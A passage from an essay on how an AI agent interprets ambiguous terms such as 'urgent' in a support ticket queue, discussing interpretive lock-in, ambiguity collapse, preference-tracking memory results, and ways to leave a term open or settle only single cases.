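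Another option is to choose the more entrenched use, the one that the most people, records or past verdicts depend on, because changing it would cause the most disruption. But a use may have more verdicts behind it only because one party judges more cases. The agent judges far more tickets than the person, which is why the certification protocol's rule for choosing a reference would usually favour the agent's use. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related danger called interpretive lock-in. Once one reading of a term has spread through documents and tools, people adapt their routines to it, and reopening the question becomes difficult. For example, when a model labels posts as "toxic" for a research data set, later studies may treat its reading as the truth. An agent's mistaken reading of "urgent" could become entrenched in the same way after 5,000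 tickets.

An agent should give the most weight to the person's current intent, because it is working on their behalf, but their latest remark is only weak evidence of that intent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests with simulated users, a memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes in preference, but it also adopted 41.2% of statements that were not changes, such as sarcasm or typing errors. Their own system followed 83.5% of the genuine changes and adopted only 8.9% of the other statements. It can keep or revise the stored preference, limit it to certain situations, add a new one, set a statement aside until something confirms it, or ask the person. They trained the system on data from the same generator as the test cases, though with different users and topics, so the difference may be smaller with real people.

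Limiting a meaning to certain situations often removes the conflict. For example, the person may want quick answers to slow reports only in the last week of the month, when customers close their accounts. The agent can record that exception and keep the January definition for the other weeks. An agent that could only keep or replace the definition would be wrong for part of every month.

If the person has changed the standard and confirmed the change on a concrete case, the agent should apply the new standard to the next ticket. It should still apply the older meaning to promises the company has already made. If the person lacks the authority to change a term that other teams share, the agent can follow the new standard within the queue under a separate label until those teams agree.

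### Terms that are better left open

Re-confirmation can also do harm by settling a term's meaning too early. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and bypasses the people who would normally debate the meaning. They accept that a model often has to choose to be useful, but they worry about what people may lose, including the chance to deliberate, awareness of borderline cases, and a say in what the word means.

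An open term can also hold a group together. The slogan "we are the 99%" worked partly because people with different grievances could all use it, and diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague so that both sides can sign. Suppose a company's sales and support teams have agreed to take special care of "strategic customers". Sales means customers who may buy more, and support means those with complicated installations. Most of these customers are on both teams' lists, so the agreement works. If an agent asks for a single definition, the teams may argue about the few that are on only one list, and could abandon the agreement.

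That openness also carries a risk, because each team may be relying on the other to look after a customer whom only one of them has in mind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give many examples of the risks they describe, but don't measure how often the harm occurs or compare it with the harm from undetected disagreement. Their warning is more persuasive for words such as "fair" or "qualified", which involve value choices, and for terms that several groups share. It is less persuasive for "urgent" in one person's ticket queue, because someone must decide which customer to answer first.

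An agent can settle one case without defining the term in general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this to judges who decide only the dispute before them and leave the general question for later. They also suggest that a model could compare a new case with examples people have already decided. For the slow reports, the agent needs to know whether to answer today. It can record that decision and leave open how slow a report must be to count, or whether slow searches count too.

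An agent can find where a term is still unclear by checking whether its own judgments change with the wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation method in which a model judges each case under several wordings of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. An agent could similarly judge each ticket under a few paraphrases of "urgent" and ask the person only about the tickets where its verdicts differ.
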